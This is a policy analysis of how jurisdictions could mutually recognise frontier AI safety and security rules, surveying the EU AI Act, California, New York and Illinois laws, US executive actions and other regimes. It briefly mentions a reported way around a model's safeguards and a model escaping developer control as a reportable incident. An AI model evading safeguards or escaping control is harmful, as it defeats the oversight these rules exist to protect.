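# Mutual recognition of AI security requirements across jurisdictions

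## What does it mean to recognise another country's safety rules?

Under mutual recognition, two or more jurisdictions each accept the other's rules, tests or certificates as satisfying their own. Governments have used it for decades to let goods, professionals and financial firms cross borders without passing the same checks twice. The idea has now come up in artificial intelligence, where companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) face separate safety and security duties in the European Union, several US states and elsewhere, although they sell much the same model in all of these places. Recognition would let the work a company does to comply with one set of rules count under another.

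Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, describe recognition as a transfer of authority from the host country, where a sale takes place, to the home country, where the product or firm comes from. Without recognition, the usual principle is national treatment, under which the host applies its own rules to everyone and must only avoid discriminating against foreigners. Recognition means that the host accepts the home country's rules for the product instead. In the best-known case, from 1979, the European Court of Justice held that Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur on consumer-protection grounds, because a label would protect consumers with less harm to trade. Recognition always comes with conditions, and governments argue at length over which differences they can accept. The parties are usually sovereign states but can also be units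 of a federation, such as California.

### Recognition and its neighbours

Three other terms are close in meaning to mutual recognition. Suppose one jurisdiction gives AI developers three days to report a serious incident and another gives them ten.

Harmonisation makes the rules the same or nearly the same. Both legislatures might settle on five days, for example. Equivalence is a finding that a different rule gives the same or a sufficient level of protection. The regulator with the three-day rule might conclude that a full report after ten days serves its purpose as well as a thin one after three, and both rules would then remain in force. Deemed compliance is a legal provision that treats a company as meeting one rule because it meets another. The three-day jurisdiction could write into its own statute that a developer who reports on time under the ten-day law has also met the three-day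 rule. It needs nobody's consent to do this and gets nothing in return. It may do so for convenience, without finding that the two rules protect people equally well.

TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from a forum of US and European consumer groups, describes harmonisation and equivalence as two ways of bringing rules together. It treats mutual recognition as an arrangement that can be based on either of them or on another benchmark, such as the importing country's own standards. A government can therefore accept a foreign certificate without judging foreign law, and it can also find a foreign rule equivalent but decline to act on that finding.

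### Five things a regulator can accept

Recognising another country's safety rules can involve very different amounts of trust. A developer in San Francisco might train a frontier model and offer it to customers in Europe, where the European Commission's AI Office supervises such models. If European law required an independent assessor to certify the model before release, as it does for many medical devices, lawyers would call that check a conformity assessment. The term covers testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product or organisation meets a requirement.

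In the most limited form of recognition, the AI Office accepts only test data. For example, a developer that has measured how much its model helps a novice plan a biological attack gives the Office the prompts, transcripts and scores. The Office doesn't repeat the experiment, but it still decides whether it was the right experiment, whether to trust the people who ran it, and whether the scores are good enough under European rules.

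A jurisdiction can go further and accept another's approval of an assessor. For example, a US authority could designate a laboratory in California as competent to test models against European requirements, and the AI Office would no longer vet the laboratory's staff, methods and independence. The AI Office would still read the laboratory's report and decide whether the model passes.

If the Office accepts the certificate too, it gives up that judgement, and the laboratory's conclusion that the model meets the European rule stands in Europe without a second review. Most real agreements cover only this kind of acceptance. In an OECD working paper, *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016) counted more than 130 mutual recognition agreements worldwide. Almost all of them let assessors in the exporting country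 test and certify goods to the importing country's requirements. The importing country keeps its safety objectives and procedures unchanged.

Recognising the rule is a much larger step. A model that meets California's requirement then counts as meeting Europe's, even where the two differ. The AI Office no longer checks the model against the European text, though it can still check whether the developer complied with Californian law. For goods, Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two arrangements of this kind, the EU's internal market and the one between Australia and New Zealand. They attributed both to unusually deep economic integration and shared political institutions.

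The broadest form of recognition covers the whole regime, including enforcement. Californian officials would monitor the developer, investigate incidents and impose penalties. The AI Office would stop supervising the company and would only review from time to time whether it could still rely on California's system. *Mutual Recognition in International Finance* (Verdier, 2011) describes similar arrangements between financial regulators, in which each accepts the other's regulation, supervision or both as an adequate substitute for its own, so that a foreign firm can enter the market without meeting all of the host's requirements.

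These five forms of recognition require increasing trust, but a government need not adopt them in order. It could accept California's rule and still send its own inspectors. Accepting a rule differs sharply from accepting a certificate because it changes who sets the standard. As long as Europe accepts only data, assessors and certificates, European law defines what counts as a safe model, and Californians only measure models against that definition. Once Europe accepts the rule, California's legislature sets the definition and can later change it without consulting the EU, unless the agreement provides for that case.

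### Two kinds of security, and the trouble with borders

"AI security requirements" here covers two kinds of duty. Some protect the model itself. Anyone who copies its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it, so a developer may have to encrypt them, limit which employees can access them, and watch for intruders and tampering. Other duties limit the severe harm the model could do, such as helping someone build a weapon or attack a power grid. These include testing for dangerous abilities, reporting incidents, and keeping a safety framework, the document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks. The two kinds are connected because a thief can run a stolen model without the developer's safeguards, so weak protection of the weights can undo careful work to limit harm.

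Many of these duties concern how a company behaves while it builds and stores a model, so an importing country has difficulty checking compliance. A European inspector can test an imported toaster for electric shocks. But when a customer in Lyon uses the Californian model, they exchange text with a data centre, and the weights may never leave the United States. The AI Office can question the model itself and learn a good deal, such as whether it will explain how to grow a pathogen. It cannot learn that way how many engineers could have copied the weights last spring, or whether the developer finished its tests before using the model internally. Checking those facts requires access to logs, documents and staff, most of which are in California.

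Trade law developed around manufactured goods. Nicolaidis and Shaffer describe a traditional division of labour in which the importing country regulates the product's characteristics and the exporting country regulates how firms make it. Importers therefore accept foreign production rules all the time, mostly without noticing. For example, anyone who buys a Korean computer chip accepts that it was made under Korean environmental law.

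Attempts to regulate how foreign goods are produced have a mixed record. In the Tuna–Dolphin cases of the early 1990s, two panels under the GATT, the treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), found that the United States could not ban tuna because of the way foreign fleets caught it, though the United States blocked the adoption of both reports. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body allowed the United States to ban shrimp from fleets without turtle-protecting devices, subject to conditions. A European rule on how a Californian company secures its model weights is more like the shrimp ban than a safety standard for toasters. Recognition would save Europe the most trouble on controls that it can hardly inspect from home, but those are also the controls on which Europe would find it hardest to notice that its trust was misplaced.

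### What trade law requires

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* provides the general legal basis for recognising foreign product rules. Under Article 2.7, members must "give positive consideration" to accepting other members' technical regulations as equivalent, even where these differ from their own, "provided they are satisfied" that the foreign rules adequately fulfil the same objectives. Article 6, which covers conformity assessment, is worded more firmly. Members must ensure "whenever possible" that they accept the results of foreign procedures, provided they are satisfied that those procedures give an assurance equivalent to their own. They may first ask for talks about the lasting competence of the foreign assessors, and they may limit acceptance to bodies that the exporting country has designated. Article 6 only encourages members to negotiate formal recognition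 agreements.

In each case the importing government decides. The EU could refuse to recognise a Californian rule if it considered the rule in good faith and remained unsatisfied. The EU's own rules would still have to treat foreign and domestic products alike and be no more restrictive than a legitimate objective requires, but the agreement lists national security and human safety among those objectives. Article 5.3 also lets governments carry out reasonable spot checks within their own territory, though these are less useful for model weights in a foreign data centre than for physical products such as toasters.

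California is not itself a party to the WTO agreement, which classes US states as local government bodies. The agreement holds the federal government responsible for the states' conduct and lets it require foreign governments to deal with Washington rather than with the states.

It is unclear whether any of this applies to frontier models. The agreement excludes services, and a model that customers use over the internet closely resembles one. Da Fonseca Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, points out that WTO members have so far avoided deciding whether AI is a good, a service or a form of intellectual property. They have still treated the agreement as relevant to AI. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's committee on technical barriers in 2021, and from 2022 China used the committee to object to the draft's broad definition of AI and to regulators'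 access to source code. However, notifying a draft law to the committee does not settle how AI is classified.

It is also unclear which production methods the agreement covers. It applies to product characteristics and "their related processes and production methods". In a dispute over seal products, the Appellate Body required a sufficient link between the method and the product's characteristics but declined to say what counts as sufficient. A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities might qualify, since the results bear on what the model does. A duty to guard the weights is less likely to qualify, because it does not change the model's output. For AI, the agreement therefore gives governments a vocabulary and a precedent for recognition, but very little that could compel it.

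### The case for recognition

Correia de Brito and colleagues write that recognition agreements are meant to end duplicate testing, certification and inspection. How much this saves depends on what the parties accept. Suppose assessing a frontier model costs *a* for the work every jurisdiction needs, such as giving assessors access, running tests and interviewing staff, and *b* for checking the results against one jurisdiction's rules. If three jurisdictions each run their own assessment, the developer pays 3(*a* + *b*). If one assessor can certify against all three rulebooks, the developer pays *a* + 3*b*. If the three jurisdictions accept each other's rules, the developer pays *a* + *b*.

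Nicolaidis and Shaffer warn that the 3*b* can wipe out the saving from shared certificates, because when the rules stay different, assessors must master each set and firms may have to make a separate version for each market. For frontier models, the saving depends largely on how similar the required tests are. If three regulators require roughly the same experiments, most of the cost is in *a*, and even a modest agreement helps. If they require different ones, the cost shifts to *b*, and regulators could remove it only by accepting each other's rules.

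Expertise may be scarcer than money, because few specialists can judge whether a model gives real help with a pathogen, or whether a company could keep a foreign intelligence service away from its weights. If three regulators each send a team to examine the same model, other models have to wait. Each team with deep access also adds a way for the model's secrets to leak, a reason for recognition that hardly arises with household goods.

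Recognition also saves time. Under a working agreement, goods enter the second market "without any further testing or time loss", as Correia de Brito and colleagues put it. A developer may replace a frontier model within months, so waiting several weeks in each market uses up a significant share of the model's useful life. The wait also delays any better safeguards in the new version.

Smaller companies might gain the most. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a report funded by Google's philanthropic arm, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) describe firms that do not know which AI rules and standards to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. They expect more consistent rules to help newcomers enter the market and to discourage companies from seeking out lenient regulators, but recognition without consistent rules could just as well encourage this.

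Correia de Brito and colleagues think that governments probably overestimated the benefits of recognition agreements at first and did not fully see the costs. Officials have to study each other's systems, negotiate, and keep checking that foreign assessors remain competent. In telecoms equipment, where such agreements are common, that expense can be spread over a great many products. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an AI agreement would have to justify its cost on a few very expensive assessments.

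## What do AI regimes require of developers today?

A developer that sells one frontier model around the world faces binding statutes in some places, voluntary arrangements in others, and a US federal framework whose text the government has not published. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine texts: six US state bills, the EU's Code of Practice, company commitments made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from the developer Anthropic. All nine call for a developer to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce its models' risks. All except Anthropic's proposal also call for protecting the model against intruders. The regimes differ more in their legal force, in who checks this work, and in what happens to a company that does it badly.

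### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies directly to companies in all 27 member states. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as software for sorting job applications, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as high-risk. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. Anyone who places such a model on the European market must keep technical documentation, provide information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. There are some exceptions for open-source models.

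Article 55 adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk in models above a computing threshold, which is lower than the American ones. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. The act does not specify which tests or security controls would be enough.

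The Code of Practice of July 2025 supplies much of that detail. It is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it writes a safety framework with defined levels of risk, decides before each release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and explains that decision in a report on the model to the AI Office. The company must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. It also commits to protecting model weights from insiders and non-state outside attackers, with measures such as encryption and access logs.

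Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the act, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Article 55 still binds companies that don't sign the Code, and they have to show the AI Office another adequate way of complying.

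These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can now demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

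### Three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new model that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

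No Californian official approves the framework or decides how much risk is acceptable. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework. There is much less basis for a suit if the framework covers every required topic but was weak from the start.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in early 2026 brought it closer to the California law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

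Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), large developers must publish frameworks and undergo annual independent audits from 1 January 2028. Auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, and give the full report to the state's Emergency Management Agency and attorney general on request. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but very few of these exist for frontier models.

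Attempts to mandate outside checks had failed twice before the Illinois bill. An early version of New York's bill included them, but the signed text did not, according to CSIS. California's legislature added them to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed them, so developers there only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The Illinois House passed the audit requirement unanimously, and OpenAI endorsed the bill.

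Crowell & Moring conclude that the three states have created what is "essentially a national framework", since their laws reach any developer whose models people in those states can use. OpenAI has published a governance framework designed to satisfy all three states' laws. A foreign regulator looking for an American counterpart to the AI Act would start with these laws, but the federal government has been trying to displace them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. The same order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override state rules. Crowell & Moring think it is unclear whether an agency could do this unless Congress had clearly given it the power.

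### Washington's voluntary framework

The administration became more interested in overseeing AI models itself in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems. CSIS reports that the White House briefly explored having the government review such models before release. The order Trump signed on 2 June was milder.

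Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies had 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the partners who would receive it early. The government's access lasts up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", so it can end well before public release. Under Section 3(c), this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

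The order is narrower than the European and state laws because its threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping someone make a pathogen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, adds that the order's voluntary structure could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the problems.

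The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has separate agreements, also voluntary, to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government issued a binding export-control directive that, as CSIS describes it, blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic then suspended both models for all customers. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies on 26 June, and that Fable 5 returned days later. Also on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 government-approved organisations, at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch in July.

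The legal basis for the directive is doubtful. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this theory applies awkwardly to access to a model's future outputs. The government could in principle have put the model weights themselves on the control list, but the category that would have covered them came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

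The directive also drew criticism from people who seldom agree. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, objected that the decision apparently followed a report from Amazon of a way around the model's safeguards, and was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to leading models undercut the president's own strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

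### Is this licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system that is voluntary only in name. He concedes that no single step creates one, but argues that after the government had forced one company's models off the market, the next company could hardly treat a request as optional. He cites OpenAI's announcement that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, and a post in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

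The administration's best reply is the text of section 3(c), and the legal point behind it is sound. An analysis in Just Security explains that the order invokes no statute that would permit mandatory licensing, so courts would quickly block an attempt to impose it. Conner's evidence concerns what companies do when they would rather not go to court. It is strong for June and July 2026, when two leading developers changed their plans under government pressure, but much thinner after that. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and did not publish it. In some ways this gives developers less protection than licensing would, because an applicant for a licence can normally read the criteria and appeal a refusal.

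The framework has remained secret. By September the nonprofit Protect Democracy was suing to enforce a request for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) noted that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it, and asked whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

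### The White House pledge

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A developer should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor should then check the monitoring again, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole process and ensure that problems are fixed.

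On paper, the pledge goes further than SB 53, which requires no outside audit. Meta signed it, having refused the European Code. But the pledge creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A signatory that skipped its audit would break a promise to the president and, from 2028, Illinois law.

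### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed proposal for a federal statute is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties. The bill would place more duties on larger developers, according to a *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Representative Trahan, a Democratic cosponsor. Every frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a framework and undergo annual compliance audits.

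Under the bill, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. The assessor would have access to unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines that risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. California's law has nothing comparable, since it mostly holds developers to standards they wrote themselves. The bill's definition is very loose, and two competent assessors could easily weigh the benefits of the same model differently.

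An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, with a right to a hearing and judicial review. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. The bill would therefore set a public procedure for situations like the one in June, when the government improvised, although officials might still invoke export controls on other grounds. Penalties would be up to $1 million a day for each ordinary violation and up to $10 million a day for violations of an emergency order.

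The bill would also bar states from setting their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the summary, it targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Congress has not passed it. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Congress had not enacted any other frontier-safety law by early December either. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The bills' prospects may be better next year. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees an appetite among incoming members for what he calls heavy-handed regulation. He adds that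 the administration prefers a light touch and could veto any bill.

### South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires developers of models above a computing threshold to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's life, to run a system for handling safety incidents, and to report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The Act is structured like Europe's, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

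Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, mostly places duties on the government. It created a headquarters for AI strategy under the prime minister and requires the government to draw up a national plan and guidelines. Businesses must cooperate with official measures. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and offer guidance, but the act contains no penalties.

The United Kingdom has no statute for frontier models. In July 2024 the government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful systems, but it had not introduced a bill by December 2026. The government's AI Security Institute, which has considerable technical expertise, tests leading models by agreement with their developers. British officials may know more about how frontier models behave than almost any other regulator, but they cannot compel a company to hand over a model. The UK also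 co-hosted the summit that produced the Seoul commitments, in which 20 companies, by CSIS's count, pledged to publish safety frameworks.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, regulate public services built on AI models. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials can order corrections or suspend a service, and other laws add fines. The measures focus on illegal content, training data and personal information, and they exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. A separate, voluntary framework, backed by the government and dated September 2025, covers loss of human control and help with weapons. China has many binding rules, but most address different risks from those that concern EU regulators.

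| Instrument | Legal force | Supervisor | Sanction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding | European Commission, through the AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; recall | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary route to compliance | AI Office | None of its own | Operating |
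| California SB 53 | Binding | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | Emergency Management Agency; attorney general | Civil penalties | Signed; audits from 2028 |
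| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for developers | NSA and other agencies | None | Framework unpublished |
| US export-control directive | Binding on Anthropic | Commerce Department | Export-control penalties | Access restored from 26 June 2026 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Commerce Department | Up to $1 million a day per violation; $10 million for emergency orders | Not enacted |
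| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Binding | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won | In force; grace period for fines |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Binding, few duties for firms | AI strategy headquarters | None | In force |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing | AI Security Institute | None | No bill |
| China, Interim Measures | Binding | Cyberspace Administration | Correction, suspension, fines under other laws | In force |

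### Who could sign for the United States?

If the EU and the US opened talks on mutual recognition today, the EU could offer a published law, a detailed code and a regulator with enforcement powers. The most similar American rules are state rules, and the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires Congress's consent for their agreements with foreign powers. The federal government could sign an agreement, but it has no frontier-safety statute for the agreement to cover.

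It could offer its voluntary framework, but the AI Office could hardly judge that framework equivalent to European law while its threshold is classified and its text is unpublished. Conner asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it might hinder even the acceptance of test data.

Recognition in the other direction would have nothing to apply to at the federal level, because the United States has no federal safety duty that a developer could meet by satisfying the AI Office.

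The FRONTIER Act would remove several of these obstacles. Its rules would be public, and the new under secretary would be an obvious counterpart for the AI Office. Its licensed assessors would resemble the notified bodies that European officials already rely on, which are independent assessors authorised under EU law to check products. But the bill would also displace the state laws, so if the EU had already accepted compliance with SB 53, it would have to decide whether the federal replacement was also good enough.

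## Where does AI law already accept another regime's rules?

The EU AI Act has a clause for accepting foreign assessors, and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois have clauses for accepting federal rules. None of these clauses would let a developer satisfy the EU by complying with California's SB 53, or satisfy California by signing the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI asked California to accept the Code in 2025, and an Illinois senator filed a bill to do something similar in 2026.

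### Foreign assessors in the EU AI Act

Article 39 of the AI Act allows an assessor from outside the EU to do the work of a notified body, on two conditions. According to the European Commission's *Article 39* page, the EU must have concluded an agreement with the assessor's home country, and the assessor must either meet the requirements for European notified bodies in Article 31 or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance". Those requirements include competent staff and independence from the companies under assessment.

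The word "equivalent" applies to the assessor, not the safety rules. A laboratory in Toronto could perhaps prove its independence through Canadian accreditation, but it would still have to test products against the AI Act. Companies would avoid a second round of testing, and the EU would keep control of the standard, as in almost all the agreements Correia de Brito and colleagues counted.

The AI Act's recitals give the reasons for its articles but create no duties of their own. One of them, on the European Commission's *Recital 127* page, refers to the WTO agreement on technical barriers and urges the Commission to "actively explore possible international instruments", in particular mutual recognition agreements. No such agreement appears to cover the AI Act so far. The EU's older recognition agreements do not cover it either, because each applies only to the product sectors it lists.

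Even a new agreement would do little for a frontier developer. Article 39 belongs to Chapter III of the act, which covers high-risk systems. The rules for general-purpose models are in Chapter V, which has no role for notified bodies, so the laboratory in Toronto would have no frontier models to certify. It might one day certify a face-recognition product built on a frontier model, but that certificate would not cover the model developer's own duties under Article 55. Even among high-risk systems, Article 39 matters only for some, because the act lets the providers of many such systems, including software for sorting job applications, do the assessment themselves.

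A frontier developer that has not signed the EU's Code of Practice can submit the safety framework it wrote for California's SB 53 as evidence that it meets Article 55 of the EU AI Act. This would save the company some writing, but the AI Office would still judge the framework against Article 55, and compliance with SB 53 would carry no legal weight in Europe.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of hardware and software products, has a broader clause on recognition. Article 34, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 34 Mutual recognition agreements* (2024), allows the EU to conclude recognition agreements with other countries, taking into account their technical development and their approach to conformity assessment. It therefore concerns the partner country, whereas Article 39 of the AI Act is mostly about the individual assessor. Under the accompanying recital, each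 side accepts certificates, marks and test reports that the other side's assessors have issued "in conformity with the legislation of the other party". Neither act provides for accepting a foreign rule, so a Japanese laboratory testing a router for sale in Europe would apply European law.

### California's clause, step by step

California's SB 53 provides for accepting an outside rule only if it is federal and covers incident reports. The clause is in section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which the legal database Counsel Stack publishes in full. Ordinarily, a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

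Subdivision (h) allows the Office to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative. It must contain incident-reporting standards that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require anyone to send reports to California.

The section does not define substantial equivalence, and the comparison could be difficult to make. A federal rule might give developers three days to report but cover only cyber incidents. It would be stricter than California's rule on timing but laxer on scope, and the Office would have to decide whether faster reporting of some incidents makes up for no reporting of others. A finding of equivalence would be hard to defend, since California's definition also covers a model that escapes its developer's control and injures someone.

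Designation has no effect on a developer until the developer declares to the Office, under subdivision (i), that it intends to use the federal rule. The state then treats the developer as complying with section 22757.13 "to the extent that" it meets the federal rule, and any failure to meet that rule becomes a violation of California law. The developer can later withdraw its declaration, and the text sets no notice period.

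Because subdivision (h) includes guidance documents, the clause could turn voluntary federal advice into a binding duty. Suppose the Commerce Department asked developers to report incidents within 72 hours, with no penalty for failing to do so. A developer that ignored the request would still break California law if the state had designated the guidance and the developer had chosen it.

Under subdivision (j), the Office must revoke a designation once the federal text stops meeting the conditions. If federal officials extended a three-day deadline to sixty days, for example, the Office would have to revoke the designation, and California would not need a new statute. The section does not require anyone to check the federal text at regular intervals, so revocation depends on someone in the state government noticing the change.

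The clause covers a small part of SB 53. A developer that used it would still have to publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, and respect the law's whistleblower protections. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* (2025) notes that the clause works even if the federal policy does not expressly override state law. Governor Gavin Newsom seems to have expected more alignment later. When he signed SB 53, he wrote that if the federal government adopted standards at least as protective, further action would be necessary to align them with the state's.

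### New York and Illinois

New York copied this design with one useful addition. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), a developer that uses a designated federal rule must send New York a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to federal authorities. California has no such requirement, so its officials could learn of an incident from federal authorities or the press instead of the developer. Sending the copy takes a developer almost no effort, and New York gives up very little by accepting the federal rule.

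Illinois requires more of a federal rule than California and New York do. Under Section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the official text of SB 315, the federal rule must match the state's on incident reporting, address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways, and require independent audits at least as strict as the state's own. A developer that meets such a rule counts as complying with the whole Illinois act, whereas California and New York would excuse it only from reporting incidents to them.

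| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the agency designate a federal rule, or must it? | May | May | Must |
| What the federal rule has to match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, treatment of catastrophic risk, independent audits |
| What the developer no longer has to do separately | Follow the incident-reporting section | Report incidents under the state's rule | Follow the act, or the matching parts of it |
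| Copies of federal reports to the state | No | Yes, at the same time | No |
| If the federal rule stops qualifying | Agency must revoke the designation | Agency must revoke the designation | Agency must update its guidance |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

How much a developer would gain in Illinois is unclear. The act treats a developer as in compliance "with this Act" to the extent that it meets the federal standard. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, takes this to cover only the corresponding requirements. If so, the Illinois whistleblower protections would still apply when the federal rule has none. A more literal reading might exempt the developer from them. The narrower reading gives more meaning to the words "to the extent", and a state agency would have good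 reason to prefer it.

The Illinois clause is also weaker on how a developer's protection ends. In California, protection ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the agency revokes the designation, but the Illinois clause lists only the developer's withdrawal. If Congress weakened a designated rule, the Illinois agency would have to issue new guidance, but a developer could argue that it remained in compliance until it withdrew its declaration.

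### Nothing to designate

No state appears to have designated a federal rule. In May 2026, the SB 53 page of California's Office of Emergency Services directed developers to the state's own reporting portal and mentioned no federal alternative (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). New York's law was not yet in force in early December, and the office that would make the decision is new. Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the office opened its registration portal for developers on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*). The Illinois clause takes effect in January.

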